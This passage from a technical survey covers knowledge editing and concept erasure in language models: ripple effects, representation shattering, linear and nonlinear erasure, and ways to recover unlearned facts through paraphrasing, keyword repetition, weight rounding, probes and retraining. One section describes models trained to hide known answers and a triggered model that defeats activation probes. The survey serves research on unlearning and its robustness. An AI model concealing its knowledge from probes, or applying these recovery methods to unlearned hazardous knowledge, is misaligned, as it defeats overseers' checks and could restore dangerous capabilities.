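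The target may also share parts with related concepts. Horses and donkeys both have legs, manes and fur, so erasing horses has failed if the model can no longer draw these parts on a donkey. It is less clear what should happen to concepts that contain the target. A centaur is half horse, so a model that can still draw centaurs can still draw half a horse. Whether centaurs should be erased too depends on the reason for erasing horses.

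Other concepts only accompany the target, as saddles and racetracks accompany horses. After horses are removed, the model should still be able to draw a racetrack, but without horses on it. For other related knowledge, the right result is often undecided. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) considers an edit that makes Reggie Miller, not Michael Jordan, the NBA's most valuable player of 1998. Logic doesn't determine whether the slogan "Be like Mike" should then become "Be like Reggie". Someone correcting a sports record would leave the slogan alone, while someone removing Jordan from the model might want it gone.

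### Why the right answer is often undefined

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, trace the difficulty to the old philosophical problem of how a rational person should revise their beliefs. New information often fits several possible worlds. If we learned that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both something else. Negative information leaves especially many possibilities open. For example, learning that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't tell us the new address. Erasure has the same difficulty because it removes an answer, usually without supplying another.

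A typical edit request also pairs a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in" with the answer "London" and gives no source or explanation. Whether related facts should change can depend on that missing context. The tower was still built for Seattle's World's Fair if it was moved to London last year, but probably not if it has always stood there. Other consequences are only probable. If biologists learn that a new species is a vertebrate, the chance that it is venomous should change, but experts may disagree about how much.

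Researchers use the term "ripple effect" in two senses. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues use it for unintended spread, as when removing virology from a model harms its knowledge of allergies. Most work on knowledge editing uses it for changes that should follow from an edit, so a large ripple effect is bad in the first sense and good in the second. "Collateral damage" is a clearer name for the unintended kind.

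### RippleEdits

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built the benchmark RippleEdits to test whether the consequences of an edit follow. One of their examples gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The benchmark then asks six kinds of question:

| Test | Example | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
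| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Yes |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Yes |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince)? | Yes |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Yes |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, other than Nicholas Carminowe? | No |
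| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No |

Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and questions whose underlying facts the model knew before the edit. Three methods that edit weights, including ROME and MEMIT, still averaged only 38% to 66%. They scored at least 86.8% in every setting when the question just used another name for the subject. But on GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 26.5% on logical generalization, about 38% on each kind of composition, and 37.6% on relation specificity, where the model only had to keep its old answer.

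In a sample of 200 of ROME's failures on GPT-2 XL, the model gave the original answer in 27%. In the rest, it either avoided answering, with phrases such as "a mystery", or gave a wrong or irrelevant answer. So in most failures, the edit changed the model's answer about the related fact, but not to the right one.

Some failures to update related facts come from the editing method rather than the model's reasoning. When Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", LLaMA scored 29 points higher on average than it did with ROME. The model could therefore infer many consequences of a fact in the prompt that it failed to infer after an edit. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* by Moteu Ngoli et al. (2026) also found that ROME and fine-tuning handled entailment poorly, although editing knowledge neurons gave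 more promising results.

### Two-step questions in newer models

Suppose an edit teaches a model that a woman is a citizen of Japan. To name her country's head of state, the model must combine the new fact with one it already knew. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, asked each of three models with 7 to 8 billion weights 213 such questions. After fine-tuning, the models recalled the new facts 97% to 100% of the time and already knew 86% to 91% of the facts needed for the second step, but they answered only 30% of the two-step questions correctly. CaKE, a method that adds practice questions written by another language model, did no better overall, at 27% to 34%.

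An edited model's score should be compared with the unedited model's score rather than with a perfect one, because unedited models also often fail to combine facts. On the same chains with the original facts, they answered 51% to 54% correctly. So the edit explains a fall of a little over 20 points, and the remaining failures reflect an existing weakness. That weakness can be severe. In one experiment in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), a model could say who a person's friend was and when that friend was born, but almost always failed to give "the birthday of X's friend".

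Shi traced the additional failures to the phrase that links the two steps, "the country she is a citizen of". The model forms an internal representation of a country at the end of this phrase, and its middle layers start using that representation to look up the head of state. In Qwen2.5, the representation was closer to the new country than to the old one in 23% of questions before the edit and in only 38% after fine-tuning. Replacing it with the model's own representation of the new country raised accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions from 21–28%, depending on the editing method, to about 55%. The rest of the reasoning still worked. Fine-tuning had changed the answer to the direct question but often left the old country in place for the second step.

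Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, therefore adds this term to fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d(s)) - e_t(o)\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o)\rVert^2}.$$

Here $h_t(d(s))$ is the activation at layer $t$ for a description such as "the country of citizenship of" the woman, and $e_t(o)$ is the original model's activation for "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan". A second term trains the model to keep its old activations for the same descriptions of three other people. With both terms, the models answered 62% to 71% of the two-step questions, more than they had with their original facts. Without the second term, they kept fewer facts about other people than after CaKE, so the method needed a separate term to preserve those facts.

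### When ripple tests and neighbourhood tests conflict

Under a neighbourhood test, such as the specificity test in CounterFact, facts near the edited one should all stay the same, whereas under a ripple test some of them should change. The neighbourhood test checks that other subjects with the same original answer keep that answer.

Suppose an edit changes Rome's country from Italy to France. Both kinds of test require Milan to stay in Italy. The Colosseum is also in Italy, so a neighbourhood test could include it and require the answer "Italy". But Cohen and colleagues list the Colosseum's country among the facts that should change, so any answer the model gives would fail at least one of the tests.

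The RippleEdits benchmark contains a version of this conflict. In one example, an edit makes Nicholas Carminowe Prince's sibling, and Prince's mother is supposed to stay the same. But one of the benchmark's logical rules infers a person's mother from a sibling's mother, which would make Carminowe's mother Prince's mother too. The two could be half-brothers, in which case the inference isn't valid, but the edit doesn't specify this. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

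Hase and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by training a small language model on sentences about an invented world with known rules. In that world, for example, a person's place of education affects their likely occupation. They used a Bayesian model to calculate what should change after each edit. When an edit should also have changed the answer to a second question about the same person, the edited model gave the new fact every time but answered the second question correctly in only 1% of cases. Its accuracy on the same two questions about other subjects was 90% and 98%, almost the same as before, so the edits would have looked precise in a test limited to other subjects.

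Edits also often disturb facts that should have stayed the same. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J with the RippleEdits benchmark. On average, the methods correctly changed 62.5% of the facts that should have changed and disturbed 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same. GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph to plan its edits, did best on both measures, with 68.2% correctly changed and 54.5% disturbed, so better propagation doesn't have to mean more disturbance. AlphaEdit came second on propagation, with 66.8%, but disturbed the most facts, 71.2%.

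Shi, by contrast, found that AlphaEdit preserved 93% to 99% of other facts. The models were different, and Shi tested facts about other subjects, while the facts to preserve in RippleEdits are about the edited subject. ROME and its descendants compute the key from the subject's name, so other questions about that subject probably produce overlapping keys. This overlap would occur whether a fact should change with the edit or stay the same.

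The same dependence on the name may explain why AlphaEdit answered only 2% to 12% of questions that referred to the edited subject indirectly, such as by calling Prince "the founder of Paisley Park Records". AlphaEdit would rank among the best methods on a test of other subjects but among the worst on a test of indirect questions.

### Representation shattering

Nishi and colleagues studied how an edit affects the arrangement of a model's other knowledge. They placed 2,048 invented entities in three circular orders, each shuffled independently. In each order, eight relations linked every entity to those one to four places away in either direction. They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through these relations. The model learned 94% to 99% of the facts and could combine relations in ways it hadn't seen in training. When they plotted its activations for one relation, the entities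 formed a ring in the correct order.

They then used ROME to change a single fact, such as which entity comes directly after entity 1. The distance of the edit is the number of places between the old answer and the new one. To measure how much the arrangement changed, they recorded the distances between the activations of every pair of entities, in a table $D_\varnothing$ before the edit and $D_*$ after it, and calculated

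$$R(D_*) = \frac{\lVert D_* - D_\varnothing\rVert_F}{\lVert D_\varnothing\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A value of zero means that every pair of entities is as far apart as before. The next table gives average results for an order that ROME was supposed to leave unchanged.

| Distance of the edit | Change in recall (percentage points) | Distortion $R$ |
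|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | 1.80 |
| 2 | −66.7 | 20.84 |
| 3 | −75.5 | 25.32 |
| 4 | −75.4 | 27.28 |

Nishi and colleagues call this "representation shattering". At distance 3, recall fell by 77.1 points in the order they had edited and by 76.1 in one that was neither edited nor protected. The three orders were independent, so a new fact in one required no change in the others, and everything lost in the other two was collateral damage. Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered recall by about 22 points.

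The growth with distance fits ROME's formula. If nearby entities have similar activations, a more distant answer needs a larger change to the weights, which also shifts the output for every key that overlaps with the edited one.

The toy network probably exaggerates the harm from one edit. In GPT-2 XL, ROME lowered the score on neighbouring facts by less than three points. But the researchers found a milder form of the effect in Llama 3, where the months of the year also form a ring. They made 36 edits to the model's answers about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another. The further the false answers were from the true ones, the more the ring deformed and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test. These results don't show that every edit would have the same effect, since a more precise method might have left the other orders intact.

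### Could a concept be removed alone, even in principle?

So far, removing "horse" without changing "donkey" has been a practical problem. Meaning holism suggests that it may be impossible for a different reason. Block (1998), in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, defines holism as the view that a belief's content depends on its place in a whole web of beliefs. Applied to erasure, the argument goes like this:

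1. What makes something the concept "donkey" includes its relations to other concepts, such as being smaller than a horse.
2. Erasing "horse" removes some of those relations.
3. Therefore what remains is no longer quite the same concept "donkey".

If this is right, asking for an edit that removes "horse" and leaves every other concept as it was is incoherent, and better editing methods wouldn't help. Block gives the premise some support by noting that students of Newtonian physics learn "force" and "mass" together, along with ways of solving problems, rather than by defining each in terms they already understand. It is therefore hard to say what would be left of "force" without "mass".

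Atomists reject the first premise. On Jerry Fodor's version, a concept's meaning is just what it refers to, and there could even be a mind with only one belief. "Donkey" would mean donkeys whether or not the model had a concept of horses. If erasing "horse" also damages "donkey", the two concepts share some machinery, and a better method might separate them. Molecularism falls between these views and ties a concept to only a few others. The meaning of "mule" plausibly includes being the offspring of a horse and a donkey, so losing "horse" would change "mule" but not "giraffe".

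Holism also has the well-known difficulty that if every change in belief altered every meaning, two people with slightly different beliefs could never mean the same thing by a word. *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis* (Jackman, 1999) argues that a moderate holist need not accept this consequence. A holist could say that many different webs of belief produce the same meaning, so the meaning of "donkey" could survive the loss of some relations. A holist could also treat meanings as more or less similar instead of simply the same or different. On either view, a request to remove only "horse" can make sense if it allows small changes elsewhere.

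Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, apply the dispute to language models, which represent words as positions in a space. They argue that the distances between words matter for communication, not their absolute positions. Moving all the words together would change every position but leave the distances the same. In small models that they trained on growing collections of text, words with frequent and consistent uses changed less. The distortion measure used by Nishi and colleagues also depends only on distances, so it measures the kind of change a holist should care about.

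But the shattering result doesn't support holism. The edit damaged the entities' places in the second and third circles about as much as their places in the first, even though those in the second and third had no logical connection to the edited fact. If the damage had come from the loss of meaningful relations, it should have been concentrated in the edited circle. Shared weights and activations are a better explanation, which an atomist can accept. The losses among horses, donkeys and zebras in image models are ambiguous because these animals are related in meaning and the models also represent them with shared weights and activations.

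Shi's results bear more directly on the dispute because they separate stating a fact from using it. After fine-tuning, a model could call the woman Japanese and still name her old country's head of state. For a holist, who thinks inferences make a belief what it is, the model has only partly acquired the new belief. An atomist can say that the model has the belief but fails to use it. The experiment doesn't show which description is right, but it shows that a direct question is a poor test of whether related inferences have changed, and the same would be true after removing a fact.

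A more informative experiment would train one image generator with pictures of horses and another without them, and compare how they draw and represent donkeys. If the second model drew donkeys equally well and represented them at similar distances from zebras and cows, its ability to represent donkeys would not depend on having a concept of horses. This would count against holists who claim such a dependence, but it wouldn't refute those who hold that the two models have different concepts of a donkey simply because only one can relate donkeys to horses.

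## Recovery without retraining: probes, paraphrases and indirect questions

Whether an edited fact seems to have changed can depend on the question asked, and so can whether a concept seems to have been erased. A concept is erased only relative to a reader, which is any procedure for recovering the concept from the model. A reader can be a typed question, a probe on the activations, or either of these used by a person who already knows something relevant.

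The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) grades forgetting by how hard the information is to recover. In the weakest grade, the model no longer gives the answer to ordinary prompts, which stops an attacker who can only type such prompts. In the strongest, neither the outputs nor the activations contain the information, which would stop even an attacker with full access to the weights. The survey describes this grade as an open challenge for large language models.

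### Linear erasure and its guarantee

The best understood reader is the linear probe, which adds up the activations with fixed weights. *LEACE* (2023) gives the exact condition for defeating it. Let $X$ be the activation vector and $Z$ the label, for example 1 if the prompt mentions a horse and 0 if it doesn't. No linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess exactly when

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z) = 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=1] = \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=0].$$

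The proof requires a convex loss, and the usual losses for training probes are convex. With a convex loss, the probe's average loss over a class is at least the loss for its prediction at the class mean. If both classes have the same mean, the probe makes the same prediction at both means, so it can do no better than one constant guess for every input.

The erasure method, also called LEACE, meets this condition with the smallest possible average change to the activations:

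$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]), \qquad W = (\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2})^{+}.$$

Here $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and $^{+}$ marks a generalized inverse. $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out what varies with the label, and $W^{+}$ restores the original scale. When the label has two values, LEACE deletes a single direction. Using LEACE to remove gender from BERT's activations for short biographies reduced the accuracy of linear probes for gender to chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

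The choice of eraser can change where a concept seems to matter. The same researchers removed part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time and measured how much worse the model became at filling in missing words. The damage was greatest at layer 11 with LEACE, which removed 17 dimensions, and at layer 6 with INLP, an older method that removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the concept readable. Removing 360 dimensions probably deletes much besides the concept, so the LEACE result is better evidence of where BERT uses parts of speech.

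### Four points that a linear probe cannot sort

Suppose the activations take only four values, $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, all equally common, and the label is the product of the two coordinates. The points labelled $+1$ are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and their mean is $(0,0)$, the same as the mean of the points labelled $-1$. The covariance between the activations and the label is therefore already zero, and LEACE changes nothing. A linear probe trained in the usual way gives both coordinates a weight of zero and assigns each label a probability of 50% at every point, but multiplying the coordinates recovers the label every time.

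(The guarantee concerns the loss, not every possible dividing line. A line that cuts off one corner sorts three of the four points correctly, but ordinary training of a linear probe doesn't settle on it.)

The model itself may read the label nonlinearly. On these four points, $|x_1 + x_2| - 1$ equals the product, and two neurons of an MLP block can compute the absolute value. A concept that a linear probe cannot recover can therefore still be available to the next layer. Deleting the second coordinate would make the label unrecoverable by any method, because the first coordinate alone carries no information about it. It would also delete anything else the second coordinate represents.

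Side knowledge can help as much as a better probe. Someone who already knows the first coordinate can read the label from the second with a linear probe. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) study a realistic case in which a hospital wants to share activation vectors for chest X-rays so that others can train detectors for a collapsed lung, but wants to hide which patients have a chest tube. Collapsed lungs and chest tubes are strongly associated in the data.

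Suppose an eraser makes patients with and without a tube look the same on average within each diagnosis. Let $m_1$ be the average vector for patients with a collapsed lung and $m_0$ the average for the others. The overall difference between patients with and without a tube is then

$$\beta\,(m_1 - m_0),$$

where $\beta$ is how much more common a collapsed lung is among patients with a tube. LEACE requires this difference to be zero. Unless $\beta$ is zero, $m_1$ must then equal $m_0$, and a linear probe can no longer detect the diagnosis. So the hospital can't hide the tube from linear probes both overall and within each diagnosis while keeping a linear signal of the diagnosis.

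He and colleagues found the leak in practice. After LEACE, a probe for chest tubes did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, so the erasure would have passed an ordinary audit. But chest tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

### Erasing against nonlinear probes

The LEACE researchers conjecture that nobody can hide a concept from every nonlinear reader without destroying other information, unless they know in detail how the data arose. Later methods therefore aim at particular nonlinear probes. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, start from the idea that natural inputs produce activations in only a small part of the space, and that pushing activations out of it damages other concepts. Their method works like this:

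1. Train a small neural network to read the concept from the activations.
2. For each activation vector, find the direction that would change this probe's prediction most.
3. Keep only the part of that direction along which nearby natural activations vary.
4. Move the vector that way, by at most 10% of its average distance to its neighbours.
5. Repeat for 60 rounds, training a new probe every eight rounds.

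The strongest version, MANCE++, begins by applying LEACE and then deleting the two directions in which the classes differ most in spread. Applied to the four points above, these steps would delete the whole plane.

Avitan and colleagues tested 119 settings. Thirty-nine pair each of 13 language models with each of three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The other 80 pair each of 40 facial attributes with each of two sets of other attributes to preserve. Leakage is the accuracy of a new nonlinear probe minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. The researchers limited how far accuracy could fall on the concepts they wanted to preserve. The table gives results for the 39 language settings, and its averages include only those in which the method stayed within that limit.

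| Method | Leakage, 1-point limit | At chance | Leakage, 5-point limit | At chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 of 38 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| MANCE++ with unrestricted steps | 5.7 | 7 of 20 | 10.0 | 11 of 32 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 of 33 | 0.0 | 34 of 38 |

Linear erasure alone brought the sycophancy probe to chance. Gender was much harder to erase because it correlates with profession, which the edit had to preserve. MANCE++ brought the gender probe to chance in 3 of the 13 models when damage to profession was limited to one point, and in 12 when the limit was five points. In the image settings, it stayed within the one-point limit for 39 of 40 attributes when the preserved attributes were those least related to the target, but for only 19 when they were the most related. Erasing a concept so that a stronger probe cannot recover it therefore tends to do more damage to related concepts.

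These results probably make the erasure look somewhat more complete than it was. The probe that measured leakage had 128 hidden units and 200 training steps, whereas the probes that guided the erasure had 512 units and 800 steps. Avitan and colleagues also used the test results to choose which round of each run to report. They accept that their measurements don't guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable, and a larger probe with more data might still find it.

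### Rewording and repetition

Most people can't train a probe on a model's activations, but they can rephrase a question. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) ran an early test of both approaches. They used ROME and similar methods to delete single facts from models such as GPT-J, then collected up to 20 candidate answers and counted an attempt as successful if the deleted answer was among them.

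One attack multiplied the activations at intermediate layers by the model's output matrix to rank words, and recovered the answer 38% of the time. The other sampled answers to automatically reworded questions and succeeded 29% of the time. Patil and colleagues could lower the first attack's success rate to 2.4% by also editing the intermediate layers, but training on reworded questions didn't stop the second attack unless the edit badly damaged other knowledge. Allowing an attack twenty candidates is generous when a question has few plausible answers, so these figures need a comparison with a model that never learned the fact.

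Newer unlearning methods have similar gaps. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) counts a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on all nine paraphrases of a question, each placed after a few questions the model should still answer well. This test raised measured retained knowledge by 6% to 28% across unlearning methods, but also by 17% for the original model. Any model does better with more attempts, so only part of the increase reflects incomplete unlearning.

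*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports high error rates on the questions used for unlearning, but much lower ones on rephrased questions about the same claims. The models also seemed to forget more on true-or-false questions than on multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank ones. An experimenter who used only one format could have reached the wrong conclusion, as with the multiple-choice tests of Guo and colleagues.

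Even when the question stays the same, sampling many answers can change the result. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tested models that had unlearned facts about invented authors. The original model's most likely answer counted as correct on 26.7% of the questions, and unlearning with NPO lowered this to 18.6%. With 64 sampled answers per question, the leakage score was 84.3 for the original model and 75.9 after NPO. After RMU it was 96.7, higher than before unlearning. RMU can't have taught the model the answers, so some of these hits must come from more varied guessing or from errors in the automatic scoring.

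### Indirect questions

A model may fail to name a person's country but still name the continent the country is on. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, published a benchmark of such multi-hop questions in August 2026, drawn from general facts and the Harry Potter books. They tested six unlearning methods on three language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Their measure of forgetting is

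$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}},$$

so 100% means that the model no longer answers any of the questions, and a negative value means that it improved. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on direct questions and three of the six indirect kinds. "Chain" questions link two facts, "elimination" questions rule out the alternatives, and "backward" questions reason from a false consequence to a false premise.

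| Method | Direct | Chain | Elimination | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| Task vector | 59.0 | 63.5 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 10.6 |
| PALU | 21.0 | 11.3 | 78.6 | 14.6 |
| Attention shifting | 5.8 | −16.3 | 71.0 | −43.9 |

The task vector method subtracts the weight change that extra training on the unwanted material would cause. PALU flattens the model's predictions at the start of sensitive passages, and attention shifting reduces attention to important words in the unwanted material.

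NPO looks fairly successful on direct questions, but the model kept most of its accuracy on elimination and backward questions. Testing only with chain questions, the usual kind in earlier benchmarks, would have missed much of this retained accuracy. No kind of question was hardest for every method, so the measured forgetting depends on the combination of method and question type.

Some of the correct answers may not require the forgotten fact. In one backward question from the Harry Potter set, the premises are that any student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and that a certain person won't, so a model can work out what follows by logic alone. In a chain question, "Europe" follows from "France", but a model could also guess Europe from a French-sounding name. A model that gets the continent right may still have lost the country, just as one that gets the Space Needle's country right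 may still have lost its city.

Qian and colleagues took questions that the models seemed to have forgotten and tried to recover the answers without further training in three ways: sampling five answers, repeating the question's key words, and rounding the weights to 4 bits. For Llama after unlearning with NPO, sampling recovered answers to 49.2% of direct questions and 59.1% of indirect ones, repeating key words recovered 30.9% and 34.0%, and rounding recovered about 82% of both. Across all models and methods, recovery was higher for indirect questions in 40 of 54 comparisons.

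These recoveries show different things. Rounding the weights can erase the small changes that unlearning made, which partly restores the original model. This shows that the edit was small, but little about where the knowledge was. Repeating key words in the prompt leaves the weights unchanged. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), which introduced the technique, attributes much of unlearning to the model focusing less on those words. In its tests, repeating them recovered about twice as much as sampling did.

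### Two readouts of unlearned models

Two papers from September 2026 seem to disagree about whether the knowledge remains in an unlearned model's activations. Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that it does. For each layer, they trained a decoder to write the answer from that layer's activations, using 80% of the questions and answers the model was supposed to forget, and tested it on the remaining 20%. On nearly every method and benchmark, the decoders recovered more than appeared in the model's own output. For example, after unlearning with NPO, the model answered a question about a year with 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct answer, 2005.

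They also prove that such a gap is possible. Suppose the activations encode a fact along a direction $v$, and moving along $v$ adds the same amount to the score of every word. The final step turns scores into probabilities using only the differences between them, so moving along $v$ doesn't change the output, however much information $v$ carries. The theorem doesn't show that real unlearning methods produce this arrangement, so the evidence for that has to come from the decoders.

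Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a forensic test that shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys. The model sees a question with several answer options, and the readout takes the activation at the last token of each. It compares these with a direction computed from questions the model knows:

$$w = \text{average over questions of}\;\bigl(x_{\text{correct}} - \text{mean of } x_{\text{wrong}}\bigr).$$

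The readout selects the option with the largest component along $w$ as the one the model represents as correct. When a prompt or special training made models hide answers they could otherwise give, the readout usually still found the answer, with an accuracy between 0.85 and 0.93 for several models trained to hide answers. On questions the models could not otherwise answer, accuracy was mostly about 0.3, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

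Unlearning with RMU, by contrast, lowered accuracy in Gemma 2 9B from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for unknown questions. In Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.36 after RMU and to 0.38 after NPO. Dingeto takes this as evidence that the knowledge is gone and not just hidden at the output.

| | Reisizadeh and colleagues | Dingeto |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | A trained decoder at each layer, which writes free text | One direction, which ranks given answers |
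| Data for fitting it | Answers from the material to forget | Questions the model knows |
| Models after unlearning | Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, Zephyr 7B | Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B, Zephyr 7B |
| Erasure means | The answer can't be decoded from the activations | No prompt, password or trigger brings the answer back |

The measurements don't conflict. A trained decoder can find information that a single direction misses, as in the four-point example. On Zephyr, the one model that both papers tested, Dingeto found only partial erasure, with accuracies of 0.46 after RMU and 0.51 after NPO.

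The type of question also matters. Reisizadeh and colleagues note that, of the methods they compared, RMU gave the lowest multiple-choice accuracy on dangerous biology (31.2%, against about 42% for NPO and SimNPO) but was substantially more vulnerable to the decoder. RMU scrambles activations, which may destroy the contrast between right and wrong options without destroying everything a decoder can use. This scrambling also makes a drop in Dingeto's readout less surprising, so the drop after NPO, which trains on the model's output, is stronger evidence.

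The interpretations conflict, and both go further than the evidence. A decoder trained on some of the forgotten answers may learn to guess the rest. The invented-author test has 400 questions about only 20 authors, so unless the split kept each author's questions together, the decoder was trained on other answers about the same author. Reisizadeh and colleagues compared their results with the original model, but not with a model trained in the same way without the material to be forgotten. Training the same decoder on such a model would show how much the decoder can guess.

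Dingeto's own control experiment shows that a failed readout doesn't prove the knowledge is absent. Dingeto trained a model to answer correctly only after a trigger and to make the readout fail otherwise. Without the trigger, linear and nonlinear probes all fell to the level they reach on questions the model can't answer, though the model still answered 71% of questions correctly when the trigger was present. It chose the right answer only 11% of the time without the trigger, well below chance, so it was probably still computing the answer and avoiding it.

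We also can't assume that RMU and NPO satisfy Dingeto's definition of erasure. Qian and colleagues repeated key words in the prompt and recovered answers to 59% of the direct questions that seemed forgotten after RMU on Llama 3.1 8B. But RMU had caused relatively little forgetting in that experiment, and the facts were different, so this doesn't refute the results on Gemma. To settle this, someone would have to apply both readouts and the prompt attacks to the same unlearned models and compare the results with a never-trained reference.

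### Three explanations for a second route

Suppose an edit stops a model from answering when asked which city the Space Needle is in, but the model still picks Seattle when the question takes another form. This can mean different things about where the fact is stored, depending on how the model finds the answer.

The network may hold a second copy of the fact, which it uses to answer the new question after the edit removes the first. If so, the fact was not located only at the edited site.

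The network may store the fact in one place but retrieve it by several routes. In that case, the edit blocked the route that the direct question uses, and the new question uses another. The fact may then be sharply localized, but not at the edited site.

The model may reconstruct the answer from related facts, such as those about the World's Fair. In that case, the edit may still have removed the fact from exactly where the network stored it.

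*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) provides the clearest example of a blocked exit. The researchers trained small networks that squeeze several features into fewer dimensions, then suppressed one feature by retraining only the part that produces the output, deliberately leaving the encoder fixed. In networks where two features lay in opposite directions, restoring the saved bias, a constant added just before the output, made the network detect the suppressed feature again. Another repair, which ignored the sign of the feature's score, failed on inputs without the feature. A recovery test should therefore include such inputs, because otherwise a method that always reports the concept will seem to recover it. Since the encoder was kept fixed by design, the experiment shows that a blocked exit can occur but doesn't measure how often ordinary unlearning causes one.

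*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares each layer's activations before and after unlearning. The activations stayed very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only later. This fits the idea that unlearning keeps a fact from reaching the output without erasing it from earlier layers, but it is only limited evidence. If a fact accounts for 10% of an activation vector's length, deleting it still leaves a cosine similarity of about 0.995, so early layers could lose the fact with almost no change in similarity.

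Two tests together would separate the three explanations:

| Test | Second copy | One store, blocked exit | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the indirect question to a never-trained reference | Fails | Fails | Answers correctly |
| Search the original model for a site whose deletion stops both the direct and the indirect answer | No such site | Site exists | No such site |

The never-trained reference must have learned the neighbouring facts, such as the host of the fair, but not the tower's city. In the second test, the deletion must leave other facts about the tower intact, or it may only have stopped the model from recognizing the name. One large deletion could also damage two copies at once, so the experimenter should check whether smaller deletions stop one answer without stopping the other. Because later layers can compensate for a deleted component, failing to find a shared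 site is weaker evidence than finding one.

Using invented facts can make it easier to tell whether a model has stored an answer or inferred it. Real facts can nearly always be partly inferred from related ones, but an invented phone number, like those in LACUNA, can't be inferred from anything else the model has learned. If a model gives the number after erasure far more often than a reference model never trained on it, the network must still store the number. Either the erasure missed a second copy, or it only blocked a route by which the stored number reached the output.

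## Recovery by further training

A little further training often brings back a concept that an erasure seemed to have removed. Many researchers take a quick return, or relearning, as a sign that the concept was in the network all along. *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the idea. Training takes the easiest path, which is to reconnect an input to machinery that the erasure left intact, because "the structure that supports the capability has never left". Written out, the argument is:

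1. After the erasure, the model no longer expressed the concept.
2. A small amount of further training brought the concept back.
3. A model that never had the concept would have needed much more training.
4. Therefore the concept had never left.

Most experiments measure the loss and the return, but only assume that a model without the concept would have learned it more slowly.

### A model that never had the concept

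A concept can also come back quickly because it is easy to learn. An image generator that has seen donkeys and zebras but never a horse would probably need few pictures to start drawing horses. To find out how much of a return is ordinary learning, an experimenter can give the same further training to a never-trained reference, a model trained like the original but without the target data. If $E_0$ and $E_1$ are the erased model's scores before and after the further training, and $R_0$ and $R_1$ are the reference's scores, the gain that ordinary learning doesn't explain is

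$$(E_1 - E_0) - (R_1 - R_0).$$

Suppose further training raises the erased model's score on a test about horses from 20% to 70%, while the same data raises the score of the reference model, which never learned about horses, from 20% to 30%. The erased model gained 50 points and the reference gained 10, so the 40-point difference counts as retained knowledge. If the reference had reached 65%, only 5 points would count, and the erased model's gain would be poor evidence that any knowledge had survived.

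The result depends on how long the training lasts. With enough training, the reference model would also reach 70% and the difference would disappear, so researchers should compare the two models throughout training. A difference of zero doesn't prove that the concept was removed, because the erasure may have damaged the model so badly that it learns everything slowly.

For a large language model, training a proper reference model takes about as much compute as training the original. Researchers therefore use small models or invented facts, or they retrain on data from which the model can't learn the tested answers.

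### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, chose such data. They start from a strict definition of removal. If $Y$ is the answer to a question and $U(\theta)$ stands for the weights after unlearning, the information is gone only if

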